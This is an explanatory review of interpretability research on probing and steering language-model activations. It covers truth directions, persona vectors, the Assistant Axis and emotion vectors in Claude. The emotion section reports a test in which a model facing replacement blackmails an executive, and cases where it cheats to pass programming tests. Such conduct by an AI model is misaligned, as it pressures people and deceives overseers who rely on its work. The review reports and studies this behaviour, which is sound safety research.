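Probes read phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered it by about 32 percentage points, compared with fewer than 5 for random directions. In some sentences, BERT then predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of", which suggests it had lost the information that a function word belonged there. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

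The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests. Erasing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much, because it leaves almost nothing of the activation. When the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered almost fully for the other five properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations. The erasure had evidently removed other information as well.

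A finding that a property is "unused" also applies only to one task at one layer. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the middle layers mattered most. BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in its computation but not at the end.

Later layers can also undo an erasure. After the researchers removed information about the 12 parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can rebuild the concept from what remains. If erasing a concept has little effect, the model may not use the concept, or later layers may have rebuilt it.

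### Changing the board in a game of Othello

Interventions are easier to test in a board game than in ordinary text, because the rules determine what the model should do afterwards. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The training data consisted of 20 million random legal games, each written only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board.

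The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization doesn't explain this, because another copy, trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%. The researchers then looked for the state of the board in the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, but probes made of small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong.

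To test whether the model used this board, the researchers chose one square and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They had to repeat this at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on the unaltered board. They then compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

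In another 1,000 positions, where no legal game can reach the altered board, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have produced such a board, so this is strong evidence that the model computes legal moves from its representation of the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model does represent the board linearly. The first linear probes had failed because they labelled each disc "black" or "white" instead of "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With the new labels, the best accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%. Adding a probe's direction to the residual stream changed the model's representation of the board as effectively as the earlier procedure, with 0.10 errors on average.

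Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. It probably has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards, although editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. This makes the representation less likely to be a quirk of one small network, but being able to read the layout from a model is not evidence that the model uses it.

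### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark applied the same idea to truth. They gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two translations from Spanish, one labelled TRUE and one FALSE, followed by a third translation for the model to label. They added a truth direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one.

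Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. The effect of the intervention on false statements is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, after}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}} .$$

A score of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means it made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. If $D$ is normally $-0.8$ for false statements and $0.8$ for true ones, and the intervention raises it to $0.4$ for the false ones, the score is $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$.

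The directions came from statements on other subjects, such as which country a city is in. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the mean-difference direction from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false Spanish translations, and subtracting it had an effect of 0.97 on true ones. Since this direction works for both cities and Spanish vocabulary, it must capture something more general than geography. The direction from logistic regression on the same examples had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't tell us how strongly its direction will affect the output.

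Marks and Tegmark also made a comparison that weakens the case that the direction represents truth. They computed another direction from non-factual text, as the mean difference between text ending in a likely word and text ending in an unlikely one. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet adding this likelihood direction had an effect of 0.70 on false translations, and subtracting it had an effect of 0.54 on true ones. True translations tend to be probable text, so pushing the model towards "probable" can produce the answer TRUE. The truth directions worked better, but some of their effect may also have come from pushing the model towards "probable".

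Keeping track of truth may help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The truth or falsity of an earlier statement therefore helps to predict later words. The model first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction.

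### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

An intervention may fail to change the concept fully, or may change other things along with it. Either fault makes the result hard to interpret. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring both faults with *validation probes*, which they trained on separate examples and used only to check the altered activations.

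*Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changed the concept it was aimed at. Let $P$ be the probabilities that the validation probe assigns after the intervention, and $P^*$ the ones it should assign. For a change to "plural", $P^*$ gives "plural" a probability of 1. Completeness is

$$C = 1 - \delta(P, P^*) ,$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For erasure, $P^*$ gives every value an equal probability, and the researchers rescale the distance so that $C$ still runs from 0 to 1.

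*Selectivity* measures how little the intervention changed other properties. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for the gap between a real task and a control task, which is a different quantity.) If $Q$ and $Q'$ are a validation probe's probabilities for another property before and after the intervention, and $m$ is the largest shift that was possible from $Q$, then

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(Q, Q')}{m} .$$

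*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S} .$$

Suppose a researcher edits a model's representation of "the boy with the keys" to make the subject plural. If the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit also lowers the probability that another noun is singular from 0.80 to 0.48, it has caused a shift of 0.32 out of a possible 0.80, so selectivity is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72$. The harmonic mean is stricter than an ordinary average when one score is low. For example, an intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is 0 if its completeness is 0.

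Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT with sentences of this kind, in which the verb must agree with the subject rather than a nearer noun. INLP and RLACE erase the subject's grammatical number, and RLACE looks for the smallest set of directions to remove. AlterRep reverses the number by using the same classifiers as INLP but moving the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack adjust the activation until a small neural network reads the new value. These are the scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

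| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear change of value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear change of value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear change of value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

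AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9 the nonlinear methods were the most reliable, and no method was reliable throughout the model. Stronger settings generally made an intervention more complete but less selective. AlterRep also had the most consistent effect on the output. BERT normally gave the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but at most AlterRep settings it gave the wrong one almost every time.

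INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, so the large difference in their completeness is surprising. The way completeness is measured may partly explain it. Canby and colleagues point out that an English sentence can have a plural subject but not a subject with no number at all. The validation probe was therefore not trained on activations like the ones erasure produces, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. A completeness of 0.33 doesn't mean that two thirds of the concept survived, but it is a good reason to prefer reversal when the concept has a natural opposite.

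A more recent method, HDMI, guides the intervention with the model's own word scores instead of a probe (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*). For "The key ... on the table", it takes the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and adjusts the activation in small steps to increase the difference. A change chosen only to raise the score for "are" can fail because it may raise the score for "is" even more. On Wikipedia sentences that test agreement, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, HDMI scored 0.89 and AlterRep scored 0.49. But on one set of Llama-3-8B tests about gaps in sentences, FGSM had a reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.63 for HDMI.

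These scores come only from validation probes on the altered activations. They could hardly come from the output, since HDMI works by pushing the output towards the desired word. The scores show that pushing the model towards "are" also makes a probe read "plural". Causal probing tests the converse, whether making the probe read "plural" leads the model to write "are". HDMI edits activations precisely, but it is less useful for testing whether a model relies on a concept that a researcher has chosen in advance.

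### Sufficiency and necessity

A direction is *sufficient* for a change in the model's behaviour if adding it causes the change, and *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour. The truth experiments by Marks and Tegmark tested sufficiency, and amnesic probing tests necessity. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, because a model may have several ways to produce the same output. Adding the direction can produce the behaviour in one of these ways, but removing it leaves the others intact.

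*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) applies both tests to an easily measured behaviour, the language in which a model replies. The study covers seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, and about 1.32 million generated texts. At each layer, Srivastav looked for the main directions along which activations vary and kept the one that best separated two languages, such as English and Chinese.

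Adding the direction was enough to change the language of the replies. Qwen3.5-2B normally answered Chinese prompts with 89.0% Chinese characters, but a push towards English at layer 18 reduced the share to 0.3%. Pushes towards English worked at many layers, and every model that Srivastav tested at all depths could be switched both ways between English and Chinese at some layer and strength.

By contrast, erasing the direction in Qwen3.5-2B's early and middle layers left the share of Chinese close to 89%. At the last layer, erasing it cut the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. So even then the model had not lost the distinction between languages and seemed to fall back on a default. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful part of a broader representation of language, but that the result doesn't prove the direction is strictly necessary.

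A dashboard control needs only sufficiency, meaning that the reply changes when the user moves the slider. A gauge needs more, because replies can also change through a route it doesn't read. Erasing the gauge's direction can reveal such a route if the model still adapts its replies afterwards.

A test of sufficiency also has to check that the output still makes sense. Srivastav steered Qwen3.5-2B towards Chinese while asking it 200 multiple-choice science questions in English. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese on 98% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%, largely because some replies lacked an answer in the right format. With strong steering, every reply contained Chinese, which would look like a better result if only language were measured, but no reply contained a valid answer.

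### Random changes of the same size

Any large enough change to an activation will disturb a model, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the direction mattered. The control is to push the model just as far in a random direction. If $\Delta h$ is the change that the researcher made and $r$ is a random direction of length 1, the control activation is

$$h_{\text{control}} = h + \lVert \Delta h \rVert \, r .$$

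In a large space, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the concept's direction, so the control disturbs the model about as much while containing almost none of the concept. At layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B, a strong push along the language direction turned English replies into text that was 99.4% Chinese, while a random push of equal size produced 2.7% Chinese. In the opposite direction, the language push reduced the share of Chinese to 0.1%, and the random push left it at 86.6%.

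Some of the larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English when Srivastav pushed them in random directions. If a disturbed model tends to fall back on English, almost any damage will look like successful steering towards English. The evidence that a model uses a direction is therefore how much larger the direction's effect is than that of a random push, and this difference can be much smaller than the raw effect.

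Erasure also needs a control that changes the activation by the same amount, and it is easy to choose one that is too weak. Elazar and colleagues matched the number of directions they erased, but not the length of the change. In a space with $n$ entries, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the activation's length. For Qwen3.5-2B, with 2,048 entries, that is about 2%, so erasing one random direction barely alters the activation. Erasing a concept's direction may remove much more, and could do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer control shifts the activation in a random direction by the length that the erasure removed.

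## How does representation engineering change what a model writes?

An intervention that tests whether a model uses a concept can also control what the model writes. In *representation engineering*, researchers find a direction in the model's activations for a high-level concept such as honesty, without first tracing the circuits that compute it. They measure the activations along that direction while the model runs, and alter them to change the output. The name comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which compares the approach to a school of neuroscience that studies patterns of activity across populations of neurons rather than the connections between individual ones. Other researchers took it up quickly, and two years later *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues,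 2025) drew on more than 130 papers.

### From paired prompts to a reading vector

To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues placed the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the model's activation at each token of the statement. Since the words are the same in both cases, the two activations should differ mainly because of the instruction.

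The next step is to subtract one activation in each pair from the other and apply *principal component analysis* to the differences. This finds the direction along which the differences vary most, called the first principal component. Zou and colleagues call this direction a *reading vector* and score new activations by their dot product with it, as a linear probe does.

The method reverses the sign of every second difference before the principal component analysis, which starts by subtracting the average and could otherwise remove the direction the differences share. Suppose two pairs give the differences $(4,1)$ and $(4,-1)$, where the first entry reflects honesty and the second is noise. Subtracting their average, $(4,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so the first component would be pure noise. With the second difference reversed, the vectors are $(4,1)$ and $(-4,1)$, and their average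 is $(0,1)$. Subtracting it leaves $(4,0)$ and $(-4,0)$, so the first component is $(1,0)$, the honesty direction. In this example, the mean of the original differences gives the same direction without any sign reversal.

The analysis doesn't identify which end of the line is honest, so Zou and colleagues used a few labelled examples to determine this and to choose a layer. They report that 5 to 128 examples are usually enough to find the vector.

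To measure a concept in a passage of text, such as how pleasant a situation is, researchers prompt the model to consider how much of the concept the passage contains and record the activation just before the answer. When Zou and colleagues left out this question, the readings became much less accurate. This matters for a dashboard because ordinary conversations don't include such a question.

### Steering by addition

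The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v .$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength. With the activation $(3,4)$, the vector $(1,0)$ and a strength of 2, the new activation is $(5,4)$, so the reading rises from 3 to 5. A strength of $-2$ gives $(1,4)$ and pushes the model away from the concept. Later layers then use the new activation.

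Researchers have to choose the layers and tokens at which to change the model's activations. They commonly choose one layer, around the middle of the model or somewhat later, and apply the change at every token. Some experiments change activations at several layers at once, or only at the tokens that name a particular option.

They also have to choose the strength, and a value such as 2 means little by itself because activations are much longer in some models and layers than in others. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore scale the vector to the average activation length $\mu$ at the layer they steer:

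$$h_{\text{new}} = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} .$$

Now $c$ is a fraction of the typical length. The activation $(3,4)$ has length 5, so if that is typical, adding 2 along $(1,0)$ corresponds to $c = 0.4$.

If the strength is too low, the scores for the next token barely change and the model writes much the same text. If it is too high, the other information in the activation is almost lost. For example, a strength of 100 turns $(3,4)$ into $(103,4)$. Most transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them, and rescaling this one to its old length of 5 gives about $(5.0, 0.2)$, which leaves little of the second entry. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which steered models as they played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, found that the text became less coherent at extreme strengths. Researchers usually try a range of strengths and have another language model score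 each reply for the trait and for coherence.

### The honesty experiments of 2023

Zou and colleagues' honesty vector correctly identified whether the instruction had been to tell the truth or to lie in over 90% of new examples. They turned it into a lie detector by adding up the readings from 20 middle layers at each token. In one test, they asked a model what it would tell a teacher if it were a student with a bad grade and the gradebook had disappeared. The detector responded when the model lied about the grade, but also when the model discussed whether a lie would raise suspicion. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless reply. These readings seem to depend on the subject of the text as well as on what the model intends, if it intends anything.

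Zou and colleagues compared the fixed reading vector with two other ways to control a model. The first is a *contrast vector*, which is computed separately for each input. The model processes the same question under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, and the difference between the two activations is the vector added. The second method trains small extra matrices, attached to the model's attention weights, to produce a similar change without the additional runs. They tested all three methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how often two LLaMA-2 chat models chose the correct answer.

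| Method | 7 billion parameters (%) | 13 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of an earlier addition method | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Trained matrices | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The fixed reading vector, the closest of these to a dashboard slider, added only 3 to 7 percentage points. The contrast vector added 17 to 18 but took more than three times as much computation.

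Zou and colleagues also found that readings of a truthfulness direction identified the correct answer far more often than the models' own choices did. In the largest LLaMA-2 chat model, the readings were correct up to 69.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the model's own choices. They concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were being dishonest. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the standard test treats the answer the model rates as most probable text as its choice, and a popular misconception can be probable text without any intention to deceive.

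### Where the steering vector comes from

The easiest way to make a steering vector is from a single pair of prompts. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference to later activations to change the sentiment or topic of the text. This requires no training, but two prompts always differ in more ways than the intended one, and the vector includes every difference.

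Nina Rimsky and colleagues (2024) instead used the mean difference in activations over many pairs of contrasting prompts to control traits such as sycophancy. Averaging over 100 pairs shrinks accidental differences between the prompts to about a tenth of their original size, if those differences are independent from pair to pair. It doesn't reduce differences that recur in every pair, such as enthusiasm in all the sycophantic examples.

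Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) steered more selectively by shifting only some of a model's attention *heads*, the parts of an attention layer that each move their own information between tokens. They trained a probe on each head and shifted the heads whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones.

A researcher can also skip reading altogether and train the vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks. In one version that Wehner and colleagues describe, each example has a desired output $y^+$ and an undesired one $y^-$. The simplest objective of this kind is to choose $v$ to maximise

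$$\sum_i \Big[\log p\big(y_i^+ \mid x_i, v\big) - \log p\big(y_i^- \mid x_i, v\big)\Big] ,$$

where $p(y \mid x, v)$ is the probability of output $y$ for input $x$ when $v$ has been added to the activations. Only $v$ changes, and the model's weights stay fixed. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* used trained vectors, one for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, to try to make a model that only continues text act as a chatbot.

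Training aims directly at the output, so it suits a slider better than a gauge. Any direction that produces the desired text will do.

Even among vectors built from contrasting prompts, different ones can change the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although the two kinds of vector pointed in quite different directions. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the model's only direction for sycophancy. Other behaviours seem to depend more on a single direction, and researchers have found that a chatbot's refusal of requests depends heavily on one.

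### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, automated the search for directions that represent character traits. They called the results *persona vectors* and concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the tendency to make things up. As Lambert explains in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, their procedure needs only the name of a trait and a short description:

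1. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each answer and take the mean difference between the two groups.
4. They repeat this at every layer and keep the vector that steers most strongly.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait. One question was what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and the "evil" answer was to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A judge model scored every answer, and the researchers discarded those that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. Otherwise, the average would have included answers in which the model ignored the instruction.

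Persona vectors can also reveal changes caused by further training. A model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues' vectors predicted such personality shifts and that steering could control them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of these directions in versions of OLMo-3, an openly available model, saved at different stages of its training. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of the initial training on text. Vectors from early versions also steered the finished chatbot, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is an angle of more than 70 degrees, though random directions would be almost perpendicular. The evil vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector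 had hardly any effect even at the end of the initial training.

How well steering works depends on the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits and had a judge model score each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were *steerable*: they scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it. Another 24 were *natural*: they scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. One trait did not respond. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy gained the most. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural.

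The natural traits may have moved so little partly because a trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points. Steering these traits downwards would have been a better test of whether their vectors work, but Zeng and colleagues steered only upwards.

Lambert reports that Feng and colleagues found that steering vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits can be combined by addition. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B and found more interference. With both vectors at full strength, in some pairs of steerable traits, both traits scored well below what each vector achieved on its own. This never happened when one of the two was a natural trait.

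Subtracting a persona vector suppresses the trait it represents. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, did this for sycophancy and hallucination in three chat models. At the highest strength, every trait score fell below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40%.

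In *preventative steering*, researchers add the unwanted trait's vector while they train the model on data that would teach the trait, and remove it once training ends. The vector already supplies the trait, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. In Tang and colleagues' tests, trait scores were 89% to 100% after training without the vector and 28% to 95% after training with it at the highest strength. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding the hallucination vector during training also unintentionally cut the success rate of harmful requests from 91% to 6%, although hallucination itself fell only to 70%.

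### The Assistant Axis

Chatbots normally act as a helpful assistant, but they can play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent the difference in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, with five instructions per role. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations for each role.

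The first principal component of these averages had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other. The models' ordinary behaviour lay near the consultant and reviewer end. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation in ordinary replies minus the average over the roles. A high reading means that the model is close to its usual character, so the axis could plausibly serve as a system-model gauge.

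Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When Qwen was assigned the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

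Lu and colleagues also took readings during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The readings stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift", but the change is mostly not gradual. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous reply.

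To test whether a low reading predicts bad behaviour, researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, took the reading, and then made a harmful request. Across 2,750 openings, the reading's correlation with the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. A low reading can show that the model has left its usual character, but not whether the new one is dangerous. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

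Instead of steering all the time, Lu and colleagues intervened only when the reading fell below a threshold $\tau$. For an axis $v$ of length 1, this *activation capping* is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0)\, v .$$

With $v = (1,0)$ and $\tau = 5$, the activation $(3,4)$ becomes $(5,4)$, just as it did with addition, while $(6,4)$ doesn't change. Capping had to be applied to several layers at once to have a useful effect (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

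The best settings reduced harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues tried many settings and chose these by their results on the same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. They then replayed some conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had encouraged a distressed simulated user to withdraw from everyone else, but with capping it suggested seeking contact with other people.

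### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed evidence from a commercial chatbot concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the readings.

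The stories were not supposed to name their emotion, but their other words may still have indicated it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated this part of the study with word vectors that ignore context, and could still decode the emotions after removing every text that named one. Decoding alone therefore doesn't show that Claude represents anything more than which words go together. The result of another test by Sofroniew and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They told Claude that a user had taken a painkiller, varying only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the reading for "afraid" rose and the one for "calm" fell.

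The researchers asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Activities that produced high readings for "blissful" tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those with high readings for "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that named an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the readings closely predicted the effects of steering (a correlation of 0.85).

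The same vectors changed how often Claude used blackmail or cheated. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised the rate to 72%, while subtracting it or adding "calm" lowered the rate to 0%. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, Claude cheated to pass the tests about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added.

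These results are hard to explain as a general disturbance to the model, because vectors of equal strength had opposite effects. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because Claude then exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher, so someone who added "calm" to prevent blackmail would also get more flattery.

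When the "desperate" vector led Claude to cheat, the text sometimes contained no sign of desperation. In such cases, a gauge of the vector's activation could show a user something that the reply does not. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests monitoring such readings as an early warning of misbehaviour.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that these representations help to cause. They make no claim about feelings. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds even this only partly justified, because the vectors change Claude's output without producing the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. For a dashboard, it matters more whose emotion a reading describes. The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point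 in the text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state that belonged to Claude. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" reading first jumped when Claude read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret.

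## Is the best direction for reading a concept also the best for changing it?

The best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best for changing it. In Marks and Tegmark's truth experiments, the mean difference changed the model's answers more than two other kinds of probe in seven of eight conditions, by their count, even though all three were about equally accurate. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, logistic regression directions were about as good as mean differences at making the model treat true statements as false.

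### Why a good probe can be a weak push

How well a probe separates two classes depends on the gap between their average readings and on how widely the readings spread within each class. The *Fisher discriminant* takes both into account. Let $d$ be the mean difference and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance, a table of how much the entries of the activations vary, separately and together, among examples with the same label. The Fisher discriminant is the direction $w$ that maximises

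$$\frac{(w \cdot d)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w} , \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d .$$

The numerator is the squared gap between the average readings, and the denominator is the variance of the readings within a class.

Suppose the mean difference between two classes is $(1,1)$, and the two entries vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 1. The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of the mean difference by that entry's variance, which gives $(0.25, 1)$, about 31 degrees away from $(1,1)$. If the readings in each class follow a bell curve, using this direction instead of the mean difference raises the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79. Logistic regression also gives less weight to the entry that varies more within each class.

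Giving the first entry less weight can be a mistake for steering, since the concept shifts both entries equally. Adding $(1,1)$ turns the average negative example into the average positive one. A push of the same length along the probe's direction adds about $(0.34, 1.37)$, which is too little in the first entry and too much in the second. If later layers depend on the first entry, much of the effect is lost.

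Real activations have thousands of entries, and researchers often have fewer examples than that, in which case $\Sigma$ has no inverse. They can use a regularised family of directions instead:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so $\lambda$ adds the same amount to every variance. In the example, $\lambda = 2.5$ gives a direction proportional to $(0.54, 1)$, which is 17 degrees from the mean difference. As $\lambda$ grows, the differences in variance matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference.

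Too little regularisation can leave a probe with almost no control over the model. Ordinary linear regression also divides by the variance, so a direction in which activations hardly vary can get a large weight from a tiny chance correlation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. They tested each probe by copying the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction into another person's activation, which should have made the model predict the first person's decade of birth. With the unregularised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A suitable penalty reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained directly on the intervention. The regularised probe was 26 degrees from that trained direction, and the unregularised one was 85 degrees from it. Larger penalties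 weakened control again.

In this case, an ordinary test on new names would have revealed the problem with the unregularised probe, because its readings became much less accurate. But such a test doesn't always reveal that a direction is poor for steering. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unregularised probe had less than a tenth of the regularised probe's error on new examples, yet pushing along its direction barely changed the output.

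### Comparing directions at the same side effect

A direction can also look better at steering simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this by measuring how much each push changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. If $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities of the next token $y$ before and after the push, the side effect is the average over 200 neutral sentences of

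$$\sum_y p_0(y) \log \frac{p_0(y)}{p_T(y)} .$$

The comparison between directions held the side effect fixed for each model and concept, at values of about 0.001 to 0.003. A side effect of this size is roughly equivalent to changing the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 53% and 47%.

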